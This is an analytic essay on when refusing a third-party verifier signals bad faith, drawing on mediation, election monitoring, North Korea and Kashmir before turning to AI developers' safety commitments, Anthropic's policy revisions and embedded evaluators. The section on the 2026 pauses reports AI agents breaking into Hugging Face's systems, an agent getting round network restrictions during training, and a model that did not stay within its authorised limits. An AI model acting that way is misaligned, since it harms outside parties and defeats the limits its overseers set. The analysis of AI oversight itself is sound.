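Nobody knows the true refusal rates, but an outsider can try to tell the motives apart by looking at what the party offers in place of the third party it refused. A builder who objects to the homeowner's brother as surveyor can offer to accept any other surveyor. If he is worried about his trade secrets, he can let the surveyor report only whether the roof is sound. He can also offer a deposit or accept payment in stages. If he offers only his word, the homeowner has some reason to suspect that he wants to avoid being checked.

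Suppose that 15 of the 20 keepers who refuse the effective verifier offer a serious substitute, but only 8 of the 80 breakers do. The chance of good faith is then 15 in 23, or about 65 per cent, among those who offer a substitute, and 5 in 77, or about 6 per cent, among those who don't. The homeowner learns more from the answer to the follow-up question than from the refusal.

The test works only if the substitute would be worse for a party that breaks its promise than for one that keeps it. A solemn declaration doesn't meet this condition, so it is no better than the original promise. The substitute must also address the original worry, which a builder fails to do by offering a longer guarantee on the gutters to a client who asked about the battens.

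A party that refuses to give something up sometimes has no alternative to offer, because any adequate substitute would reveal the same secret or concede the same status. Saddam Hussein could hardly have proved to Washington that he had no weapons of mass destruction without also proving it to Tehran.

### Which mediators warring parties turn down

*Fear of rejection* (Melin, Gartner and Bercovitch, 2013) examines why so many offers of mediation in international conflicts fail. Third parties tend to offer to mediate when a conflict is intense, when an agreement looks likely and when they have ties to the conflict. The paper finds that the warring parties are less willing to accept mediation under these same conditions.

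The finding fits several of the reasons for refusal. A third party with ties to the conflict probably has aims of its own, and may also have more power over the parties. Two sides close to agreement may not need help. The pattern shows that enemies choose their mediators with some care, but not whether those who refuse mediation keep or break their agreements.

Danneman, by contrast, studied civil wars between 1945 and 1999 in which states offered to mediate. Warring parties were 11 percentage points more likely to accept an offer from a state that was able and willing to punish them for negotiating in bad faith. Danneman treats nearby major powers as the clearest examples of such states, and distant smaller states as the opposite.

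In Danneman's explanation, each side may fear that the other will use the time spent bargaining to rearm. If a strong mediator will punish anyone who comes to the table and then rejects reasonable offers, stalling becomes less attractive, and a suspicious party can risk talking. A strong mediator therefore deters a party that plans to cheat but attracts one that fears being cheated. If the attraction is often the larger effect, as Danneman's figure suggests, then refusing a strong and interested mediator is unusual, and the opponent has more reason to ask why the party refused.

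The two studies cover different kinds of conflict, which may explain why an intermediary's ties to the conflict seem to deter parties in one and reassure them in the other. Danneman also finds that strong, interested mediators produce settlements at a rate about 90 percentage points higher than weak, uninterested ones. An effect that large would leave almost no room for other factors, so the estimate probably depends heavily on the statistical model or the choice of cases.

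A party may also refuse a strong mediator because the mediator will eventually leave. In *Agreement without peace* (2008), Beardsley examined international crises between 1918 and 2001 and argued that mediation helps the two sides settle in the short run but can create artificial incentives. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, these incentives may leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. His book *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) develops the argument. Social Science Space's *The study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (2012) summarises the book's conclusion that relying on mediation makes a later relapse more likely, while rejecting it risks more bloodshed now. This trade-off is sharpest when the mediator uses heavy-handed leverage.

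In the builder's case, the homeowner needs a third party who can make the builder expect to lose at least 6 by breaking a promise. Suppose a mediator can impose an expected loss of 8 this year, but will have lost interest in two years and be able to impose only 3. A promise due then is not credible, so the homeowner has an honest reason to refuse the mediator.

Scholars dispute how strong this effect is. Gartner and Bercovitch, in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, point out that mediators get the hardest disputes, whose settlements would tend to be short-lived anyway, and argue that mediation itself makes settlements more likely to last. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, re-examine the published evidence and contend that the theory either doesn't imply later instability or implies it only under unrealistic assumptions. In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*,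 Beardsley accepts that lighter forms of mediation do less for lasting peace than he had first found, but maintains that Ruhe and Volg's method misses important ways of testing the theory. A party can therefore reasonably refuse a heavy-handed mediator for fear of a later relapse, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that refusing is generally wiser.

### Why governments that cheat invite observers

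Election observers can't punish a government that steals an election, and they can enter a country only if its government invites them. Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milošević all sought reputable foreign observers (Hyde 2011, *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*), even though a government that plans to cheat might be expected to keep them out. By 2006, observers were present at more than 80 per cent of the world's elections.

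Hyde argues that governments invite election observers because refusing them makes an election look dishonest. Donors, investors and other states wanted to reward countries that were becoming democratic, but could not easily tell which ones were. Some leaders who were holding honest elections invited observers to prove it. Other leaders copied them, and in time outsiders came to assume that any government with a plausibly honest election would invite observers. When Egypt refused them in 2005, commentators called the presidential election a charade before it took place. When Iran refused them in 2009, politicians abroad cited the refusal as a reason to think the result was false.

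Suppose a government that cheats in elections gains 10 in aid, trade and respect if outsiders believe the elections are honest. If it invites observers, they have an even chance of catching the fraud, which would leave the government with a loss of 4 instead of the gain. Inviting them is then worth 3 on average. If outsiders give a government without observers the benefit of the doubt half the time, refusing observers is worth 5, so the government refuses. Once outsiders treat refusal as proof of fraud, refusing is worth nothing, and the government invites observers even though it still cheats.

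As accepting a verifier becomes normal, refusal becomes stronger evidence of cheating and acceptance becomes weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose that only 2 per cent of honest governments now refuse observers, and 20 per cent of cheats do. Starting again from even odds, a refusal lowers the chance of an honest election to 9 per cent, but an invitation raises it only to 55 per cent, so outsiders have to read the observers' report.

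A government is expected to invite election observers only when others are unsure whether it is democratic. Hyde notes that nobody expected established democracies to invite observers as the practice spread in the 1990s, and that Chile was no longer under suspicion once others accepted its return to democracy. One-party states had little to gain from observers, since nobody would have believed them.

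Like the medieval judge, observers depend on how others react to their reports, and how strongly others react is uncertain. Hyde links critical reports to uprisings, aid cuts and exclusion from international bodies, but says the evidence comes from individual cases rather than rigorous comparison across countries.

Governments also learn to cheat in ways observers are likely to miss, or invite friendlier observers alongside the critical ones. Hyde and Emily Beaulieu, quoted on the political science site Good Authority, found that opposition parties are more likely to boycott an election when international monitors attend. The opposition has the most to lose from a stolen election that foreigners have certified, so it too may have good reason to reject a third party.

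### North Korea, Seoul and Beijing

In 2018 and 2019 South Korea's mediation led to three meetings between President Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. At the second, in Hanoi, they failed to agree on how much sanctions relief North Korea should get and how much of its nuclear programme it should give up. By July 2020 North Korea no longer wanted South Korea to mediate. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В МИД КНДР заявили о нежелании вести переговоры с США* (2020), a North Korean foreign ministry official, Kwon Jong Gun, said that Seoul's wish to bring the United States and North Korea together was only making relations between the Koreas worse.

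North Korea learned in Hanoi that Seoul could not bind Washington. South Korea could not lift American or United Nations sanctions, or promise that the United States would not attack. Daily Sabah's *Trump courts Kim Jong Un* cites the analyst Jenny Town, who says North Korea now wants the United States to end policies it considers hostile and to accept its nuclear status, or at least to declare that denuclearisation is no longer the goal. Only Washington can make these concessions, so Seoul's mediation fails for two of the six reasons.

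China accounts for most of North Korea's trade, so it has far more leverage over Pyongyang than South Korea does. China hosted the six-party talks from 2003, but North Korea kept pressing for direct talks with the United States. The clearest progress came in early 2007, after American and North Korean envoys had met on their own in Berlin. China had its own aims, including a quiet border, and had voted for sanctions after the nuclear test of 2006. North Korea left the six-party talks in 2009. It may have thought that South Korea was too weak to be a useful intermediary and that relying on a country as powerful as China was risky.

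The test of substitutes can have different results at different times. After the Hanoi meeting, North Korea's foreign minister said his government had offered to dismantle its plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon, with American experts present, in return for the lifting of some sanctions. North Korea was refusing a go-between but offering to let the United States, the beneficiary, check for itself. This substitute was serious but limited, because it would not have covered existing weapons or any enrichment plants elsewhere.

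North Korea has made no comparable public offer in 2026. In August Trump cut short a military exercise with South Korea and said he hoped to meet Kim. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the gesture "unworthy of comment", and North Korea fired about a dozen missiles into the sea. MTPR's *As Trump courts Kim, Pyongyang ups price while Seoul fears being sidelined* (2026) quotes the political scientist Kuyoun Chung, who thinks she was demanding more in return for a meeting rather than ruling one out. According to the same report, North Korea was able to do this because it formally gave up the goal of reunification in 2023, has a defence pact with Russia and has revived its ties with China, all of which leave Seoul very little room to mediate.

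In November Trump visited the Philippines and China without meeting Kim. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the two sides had explored a meeting but North Korea set conditions Washington could not accept. A North Korean diplomat reportedly threw an unopened letter from Trump in front of an American representative at a United Nations meeting. A Trump administration official denied any push for a summit.

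North Korea's preference for dealing with Washington rather than Seoul is weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise, since a sincere government would also want to talk to the one that can grant concessions. Its unwillingness to offer any limit on its weapons in return is stronger evidence, but even that may show only that Kim now has less need of a bargain, not that he would break one.

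### India and Kashmir

India once accepted outside involvement in its dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir. It took the dispute to the United Nations Security Council in January 1948, and in 1966 it accepted Soviet mediation at Tashkent after the war of 1965. Its position changed after it won the war of 1971. In the Simla Agreement of 1972, the two countries undertook to settle their differences through bilateral negotiations, or by other peaceful means on which both agreed. India has since treated this as ruling out mediation over Kashmir. The agreement does allow a mediator if both countries consent, so India can veto one.

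In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Trump announced the ceasefire and offered to help find a solution for Kashmir. Pakistan thanked him, but India said that officers of the two armies had arranged the ceasefire directly. In June the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Trump that India did not accept mediation and never would.

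India refuses mediation over Kashmir largely because it regards the region as its own territory, and a mediator would reopen a question it considers settled. India is also much stronger than Pakistan and holds the Kashmir Valley. *Negotiation or Mediation* (Bercovitch and Jackson, 2001) found that states tend to negotiate directly when they are roughly equal in power, and that mediation is more common between unequals. An outsider who evens the balance helps the weaker party at the stronger one's expense. Pakistan therefore has reason to welcome mediators and India to refuse them, whether or not either is acting in good faith.

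India does accept outside help when it doesn't raise the question of status. In 1999, after Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, President Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister at a meeting in Washington to withdraw them. India declined to attend but welcomed the result. In 2021 the Indian and Pakistani armies announced that they had agreed to observe a ceasefire along the same line. An Emirati ambassador said afterwards that his country had helped to bring it about, help that India could accept as long as nobody called it mediation.

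India also distinguishes between third parties under the Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered in 1960. In a dispute over two dams, India took part in proceedings before a neutral expert, who decides technical questions, but boycotted a court of arbitration that could interpret the treaty against it. India may have had good legal grounds for this, but it chose the third party with less power over it.

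India offers bilateral talks instead of mediation. After the fighting in 2025, Modi said India would discuss only terrorism and the return of the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. India argues that talks are pointless while Pakistan shelters militants. Still, talks restricted to Pakistan's concessions are not much of a substitute for mediation.

### What a direct tie needs

In a direct tie, the promisor and beneficiary can reward or punish each other without an intermediary. Removing an intermediary doesn't create such a tie. Without a third party, *v* alone has to match *g*, and when both sides make promises, it has to do so for each side.

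For a direct deal to work, each side must be vulnerable to the other, and both must expect to keep dealing. Suppose each could gain 10 by cheating, and the relationship is worth 18 to one side and 3 to the other. The first would keep its promises but would have no reason to believe the second's. The relationship's value can also drop suddenly, for example when an election is near and a government cares less about later years. The same conditions apply to the agreements that some AI developers have made directly with government institutes.

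Bercovitch and Jackson also found that states tend to negotiate directly when a dispute is fairly simple and not very violent, and turn to mediators when it is long, complex and bitter. This is consistent with the argument above, because each side in a simple dispute can see whether the other has kept its word, while neither side in a bitter one expects much from the future. But the finding is about when states choose direct talks, not whether the resulting agreements hold.

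The United States and North Korea meet these conditions poorly. They hardly trade, and a new American president can reverse the last one's policy. They can threaten each other with terrible harm, but neither would go to war over a late oil delivery or a hidden laboratory, so fear of war deters only breaches serious enough to start one. They can safely exchange a series of steps that each can undo, such as a pause in missile tests for a pause in military exercises. Giving up warheads is much harder to undo, so it would require a relationship that the two countries don't yet have.

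For decades, India and Pakistan have directly exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. They did so again in 2026, less than eight months after they had struck each other's territory with aircraft and missiles. Each has reactors the other could hit, and each will want the same protection next year. Nobody checks that the lists are complete, but a country that leaves a site off its list gives up the promised protection for that site.

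## What AI developers have promised and how they have kept it

Most people who rely on an AI developer's safety promises lack the kind of leverage over it that India and Pakistan have over each other. The main beneficiary is the public, which would suffer if a model helped someone build a weapon or broke into computer systems on its own. Governments also rely on these promises when they decide whether to legislate, as do rival developers that hold back because they believe others will.

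Customers have the most obvious leverage, since they can take their business elsewhere, but they don't always want the developer to keep its promise. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of the safety policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he mentions that Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons also block some harmless requests, and that customers complain and ask for exemptions.

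A developer that breaks a promise mainly gains time. Suppose a safeguard would delay a new model by two months. If every developer accepts the same delay, each loses $20 million by selling its model a little later. If one developer waits and its rivals don't, they take some of its customers for good, and it loses $200 million. The gain from breaking the promise, *g*, is therefore $20 million or $200 million, depending on what the rivals do. An expected penalty of $50 million would hold the developer to its promise only if its rivals also wait.

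Developers have made four main kinds of promise, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Promise | Example | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model | The results that the company publishes |
| To disclose | Publish a report on risks every few months | Whether the report appears, but not what it leaves out |
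| To admit outsiders | Hire an external auditor, or let evaluators work inside the company | Whether they got in, if either side announces it |
| To pause | Stop training if safeguards fall behind | Almost nothing, because training takes place in private data centres |

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting the models from theft. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public documents.

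The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, using the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point for an item only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Scores on individual items varied even more.

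| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. They averaged 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but 17 per cent fits the company scores it reports.) The next lowest average was 34.4 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

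Every company kept its promise to report what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Few could show that they had kept promises that required spending money or giving the government inside access. One would expect this pattern if companies had mostly promised things they already wanted to do, although Wang and colleagues could not tell how the companies would have behaved without the commitments.

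A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it. Only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to discuss it publicly. Secrecy about rewards is much harder to justify, because nobody will claim a reward they haven't heard of. The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. For most of the promises, a member of the public who suspected a company of breaking its word could not have proved it, so *p*, the chance of proof, was close to zero.

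### Safety frameworks that are hard to violate

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall came from lacking commitments that at least one developer had already made.

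Independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the role of internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. If nobody inside a company checks whether staff follow the policy, an outside verifier will have few records to start from.

The wording of the frameworks is an even bigger obstacle. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Even an inspector with complete access could not report a breach of such a promise, because nothing the company did would count as one. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not clearly define a violation.

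The scores rate documents rather than conduct, and they depend on a demanding standard that one of the evaluators had helped to propose. A company with a vague framework may be careful in practice, but only by choice. A change of management or a bad quarter could end that care, and no one could point to a broken promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of these frameworks, contained an unusually clear promise to pause training or delay a release whenever the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

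Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed one in an extreme emergency, and the next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The new policy keeps the protections already in place but turns more demanding ones, such as security against theft by a hostile state, into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

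Anthropic now promises disclosure instead of the pause. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals against which it will grade itself. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic judges that it has removed a significant amount from the published version. A third party also checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

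Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any one company, including a level of security that the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who was blunter about competition, asking what sense there was in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

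Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made honest reporting harder. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a "yes" could have forced it to stop work for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think it made unreasonable judgements. This is an extreme case of the captured verifier, because the promisor and the verifier were the same company. Removing the penalty makes it easier to report honestly, but it also lets the company report a high risk and carry on, so a report leads to restraint only if somebody else reacts.

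Critics reply that people had already relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that it still broke them and should lose trust as a result. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that Anthropic had bound itself with the policy. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, but objects that Anthropic gained acceptance from people worried about AI by making a promise that it later withdrew. Like a builder who is paid in advance, Anthropic had received much of the benefit of its promise before the time came to keep it.

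This criticism is persuasive about the past, even though anyone could have read the exceptions. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But dropping the promise may have changed the risk of a dangerous release only slightly. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the revision but later viewed it more favourably, had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

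### When a promise should be allowed to change

A promise made in 2023 about the AI systems of 2026 was bound to be partly wrong. Karnofsky argues that a rigid rule can divert staff from more useful safety work, or lead them to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. A pause by one careful company might also do no good, because if its rivals continue, a developer that may care less about safety will build the dangerous model anyway. These serious arguments also apply to many long-term contracts.

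These arguments support allowing changes, but they do not settle who should decide on them. A builder whose promise no longer makes sense still needs the homeowner to release him from it. Anthropic chose the changes to its policy itself. In a review of the policy's first year, it reported several small lapses, including tests it had finished three days late. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) publishes these changes in a log, so outsiders can at least see that the terms have changed. The policy then changed four more times in less than five months, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) taking effect on 8 July.

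One of these revisions gave some control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created and that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the choice of reviewers has required its approval. Another revision only made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which does not commit it to pausing.

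A developer could address the fear of falling behind by promising to pause if its main rivals also paused, just as the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only when both players have delegated. In the example of the two-month delay, this would keep *g* at 20, because the developer would never have to wait while others went ahead. The new policy includes a weaker version of this promise, in which Anthropic commits to making a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

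Karnofsky doubts that the race to build powerful AI is mainly a coordination problem. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If so, a promise to pause only if those companies also pause would never take effect. Even if he is wrong, developers would still need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

### The White House accord of September 2026

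In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging AI developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government did not publish the voluntary framework behind the order, so the public can't tell whether anyone has broken the promises in it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to release the framework.

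The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public but only a page long. Trump announced it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

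Under the accord's four layers, companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and oversee the controls. Companies that followed the accord would fill some of the gaps Stelling and colleagues found.

Nobody can enforce it in court. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will use. In Gujarat, auditors who met strict formal requirements still misreported pollution when the plants chose and paid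 them, so calling the auditors "independent" will mean little until someone settles who chooses them and what standards they use.

The auditor's findings also go to a committee of the company's directors. Directors can replace a chief executive, so a bad report might well have consequences. But they also answer for the company's commercial success, so they would have to weigh the warning against the cost of a delay. Customers, governments and the public can react only if the company, or someone inside it, tells them what the auditor found.

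### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Developers then took several steps that must have cost them time and money:

- On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls.
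- OpenAI also stopped part of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August. It describes both steps in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- In September, after an agent got round network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards.
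- OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

These steps count against the view that a leading developer will never slow down alone. In February Karnofsky had written that he did not expect any such company to pause significantly because of a safety policy. The pause of 7 August comes closest to a counterexample, because OpenAI linked it to a risk level it had defined in advance. But it covered only some of the work on one model, and OpenAI began releasing that model to selected customers less than four weeks later. The blogger thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own real disadvantage. Several weeks without some of its training hardly settles whether Anthropic has done so.

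Most of the pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or could have exposed them to lawsuits. Such pauses don't show that a developer would stop because of a safety warning before anything had gone wrong. Careful and careless developers would both have had good reason to stop after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's decision to do so is weak evidence of which kind it is. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

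Shelving the newer model is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before release, when a less cautious company might have released the model anyway. But OpenAI chose when to stop training and kept the right to decide when to resume, and the public had little evidence beyond the company's word that training had stopped.

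## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders could not tell how far the pauses of 2026 went, because nearly all the evidence was inside the companies. In September, two developers offered to let outsiders examine it. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed his company to admitting independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said they would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

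Outsiders who assess AI companies from the inside are usually called embedded assessors. Developers had previously asked outsiders to test what a model could do and look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Someone who only tests a model doesn't learn what the company's own tests found, or whether its staff followed its safety policy.

An embedded assessor can therefore raise *p*, the chance that someone proves a breach. The pledges gave nobody a new power to punish a developer, so *q* and *c* did not change. How much *p* rises depends on the terms, which the companies negotiated for weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more open during the talks.

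### The conditions evaluators asked for

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They wanted every leading AI developer to embed evaluators, on at least five conditions:

1. The evaluators must be independent. No AI developer may own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay must not depend on what they find.
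2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. The evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak to the company's board. A developer may remove information only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
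4. A developer must not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering finding, for example by suing it, and the evaluator's funding should be secure if that happens.
5. The evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter addresses three of the five powers that can compromise a verifier's independence (payment, access and publication) and partly addresses a fourth, dismissal. It leaves the fifth, selection, to the developer, which only has to pick someone independent. The regulator in Gujarat could make plants accept auditors chosen at random, but nobody who signed the letter had that kind of authority over an AI company.

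Several signatories lead or work for organisations that do outside assessments, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They had an obvious interest in generous access but not in a lottery that might assign a developer to another organisation.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced the first of the new arrangements, with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as the assessor. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

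NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

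Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, and they report to an authority that can punish it. METR also works inside the company it assesses, but no regulator backs it.

Other assessors at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only assessor in the highest. Those in the middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

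Requiring the developer's permission to publish could allow the kind of ratings shopping that misled bond investors. A developer with several reviewers in the lowest tier could publish the favorable reviews and withhold the others. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

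### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors of its own: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offered them "deep access", including some of the source code, training data and monitoring systems that its researchers use. It also linked the programme to the White House accord.

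The four have different jobs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

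| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | A team of six | People whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, with more only if OpenAI agrees |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it | Interviews are not among the announced terms |
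| Publication | METR's own findings, without a veto | Two reports, using what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce's own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined kinds of information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
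| Disagreements | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and publish what access OpenAI refused |

Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the companies for this work. METR accepts free access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and lend it devices and a workspace. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the terms Transluce lists don't cover who could end it early. Apollo's team will stay for four months.

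METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Refusing that much money is good evidence that Goodfire is independent. Still, an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses if that company might return with a better offer.

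### How far this falls short of the pledge

Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Critics said the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "tell you what you're missing", but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to them. She also said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

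Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had let in credible assessors without being forced to. But he concluded that the company had not met Altman's commitment, and he noted that its announcement mentioned the White House accord and left out the September pledge.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that assessors had a way to get company statements about things they had learned informally.

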